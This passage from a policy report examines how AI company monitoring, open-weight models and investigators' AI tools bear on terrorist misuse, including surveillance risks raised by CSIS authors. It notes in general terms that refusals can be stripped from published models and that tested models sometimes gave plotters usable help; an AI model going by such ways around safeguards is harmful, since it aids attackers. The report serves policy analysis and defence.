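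The tests also measured only the models' answers, and not whether the companies would have noticed who was asking. A company might flag a user even if its model answered the question, or overlook a user its model refused. Using a model that gives usable help a third of the time could therefore still expose a plotter if the company monitors its users well.

### Models that no company watches

All of this monitoring depends on a company running the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what other people ask their own copies, report those users or recall the model. CSIS found that one model-sharing website hosted 368,944 text-generation models in May 2026. It also says many independent developers have had little incentive to add safeguards.

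This weakens the objection to the substitution argument without removing it. The best open-weight models trail the leading ones by some months, so if a new ability appears first in a hosted model, companies have about that long to watch how people misuse it. After that, the same ability may be available in a model that nobody monitors. Monitoring therefore allows time for other defences, such as checks on dangerous materials. It also matters in practice because the insurgents and attackers described earlier mostly used ordinary commercial chatbots.

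A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to take most precautions before release. It can test how often the model refuses dangerous requests, as Reflection AI did with Beam, but other people can remove the refusals once the model is published. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that users can extract less of it. This probably gives only limited protection against hacking, which draws heavily on general programming skill, but it may work better for subjects that depend more on particular facts.

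Tech Against Terrorism does not want governments to ban open models, which have many legitimate uses. It asks developers to test for terrorist misuse before release, and governments to track the circulation of models whose safeguards have been removed. Tips from the public and from informants can still expose a plotter who uses an open model.

### AI in the hands of investigators

Investigators can use AI too, which could make every contact and purchase riskier for a covert group. The CSIS brief predicts that AI will help them spot suspicious purchases and unusual travel, analyse financial transactions and connect scattered data. It also describes systems that follow vehicles through drone and satellite images, and others that look for recruiters and signs of radicalisation on social media. A small group leaves fewer traces than a large one, but staying small gives less protection if software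 can connect those traces.

Better analysis helps only if someone acts on it. Japanese police had warnings about Aum Shinrikyo, and OpenAI's staff had read Van Rootselaar's conversations, but neither treated the matter as urgent. A system that produced thousands of extra alerts could make this worse by burying the important ones.

In their CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian are just as concerned about what governments might do with these tools. Terrorism is so rare that most of the people a system flags with a high threat score may be innocent. Poorly designed systems could also amplify discrimination. Officials may trust a score even when the evidence behind it is weak, a tendency known as automation bias. Governments may also accept weaker evidence against foreigners entering the country than they would in a criminal case against a citizen.

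Byman and Subrahmanian think one of the greatest long-term dangers may be that surveillance built for counterterrorism becomes a means of political control. They recommend judicial review and independent audits of the companies' claims, with expert bodies working under government oversight. This would guard against a company that exaggerates what its system can do, but it would protect less well against a government that wants to use the system on its opponents, which is why judicial review matters.
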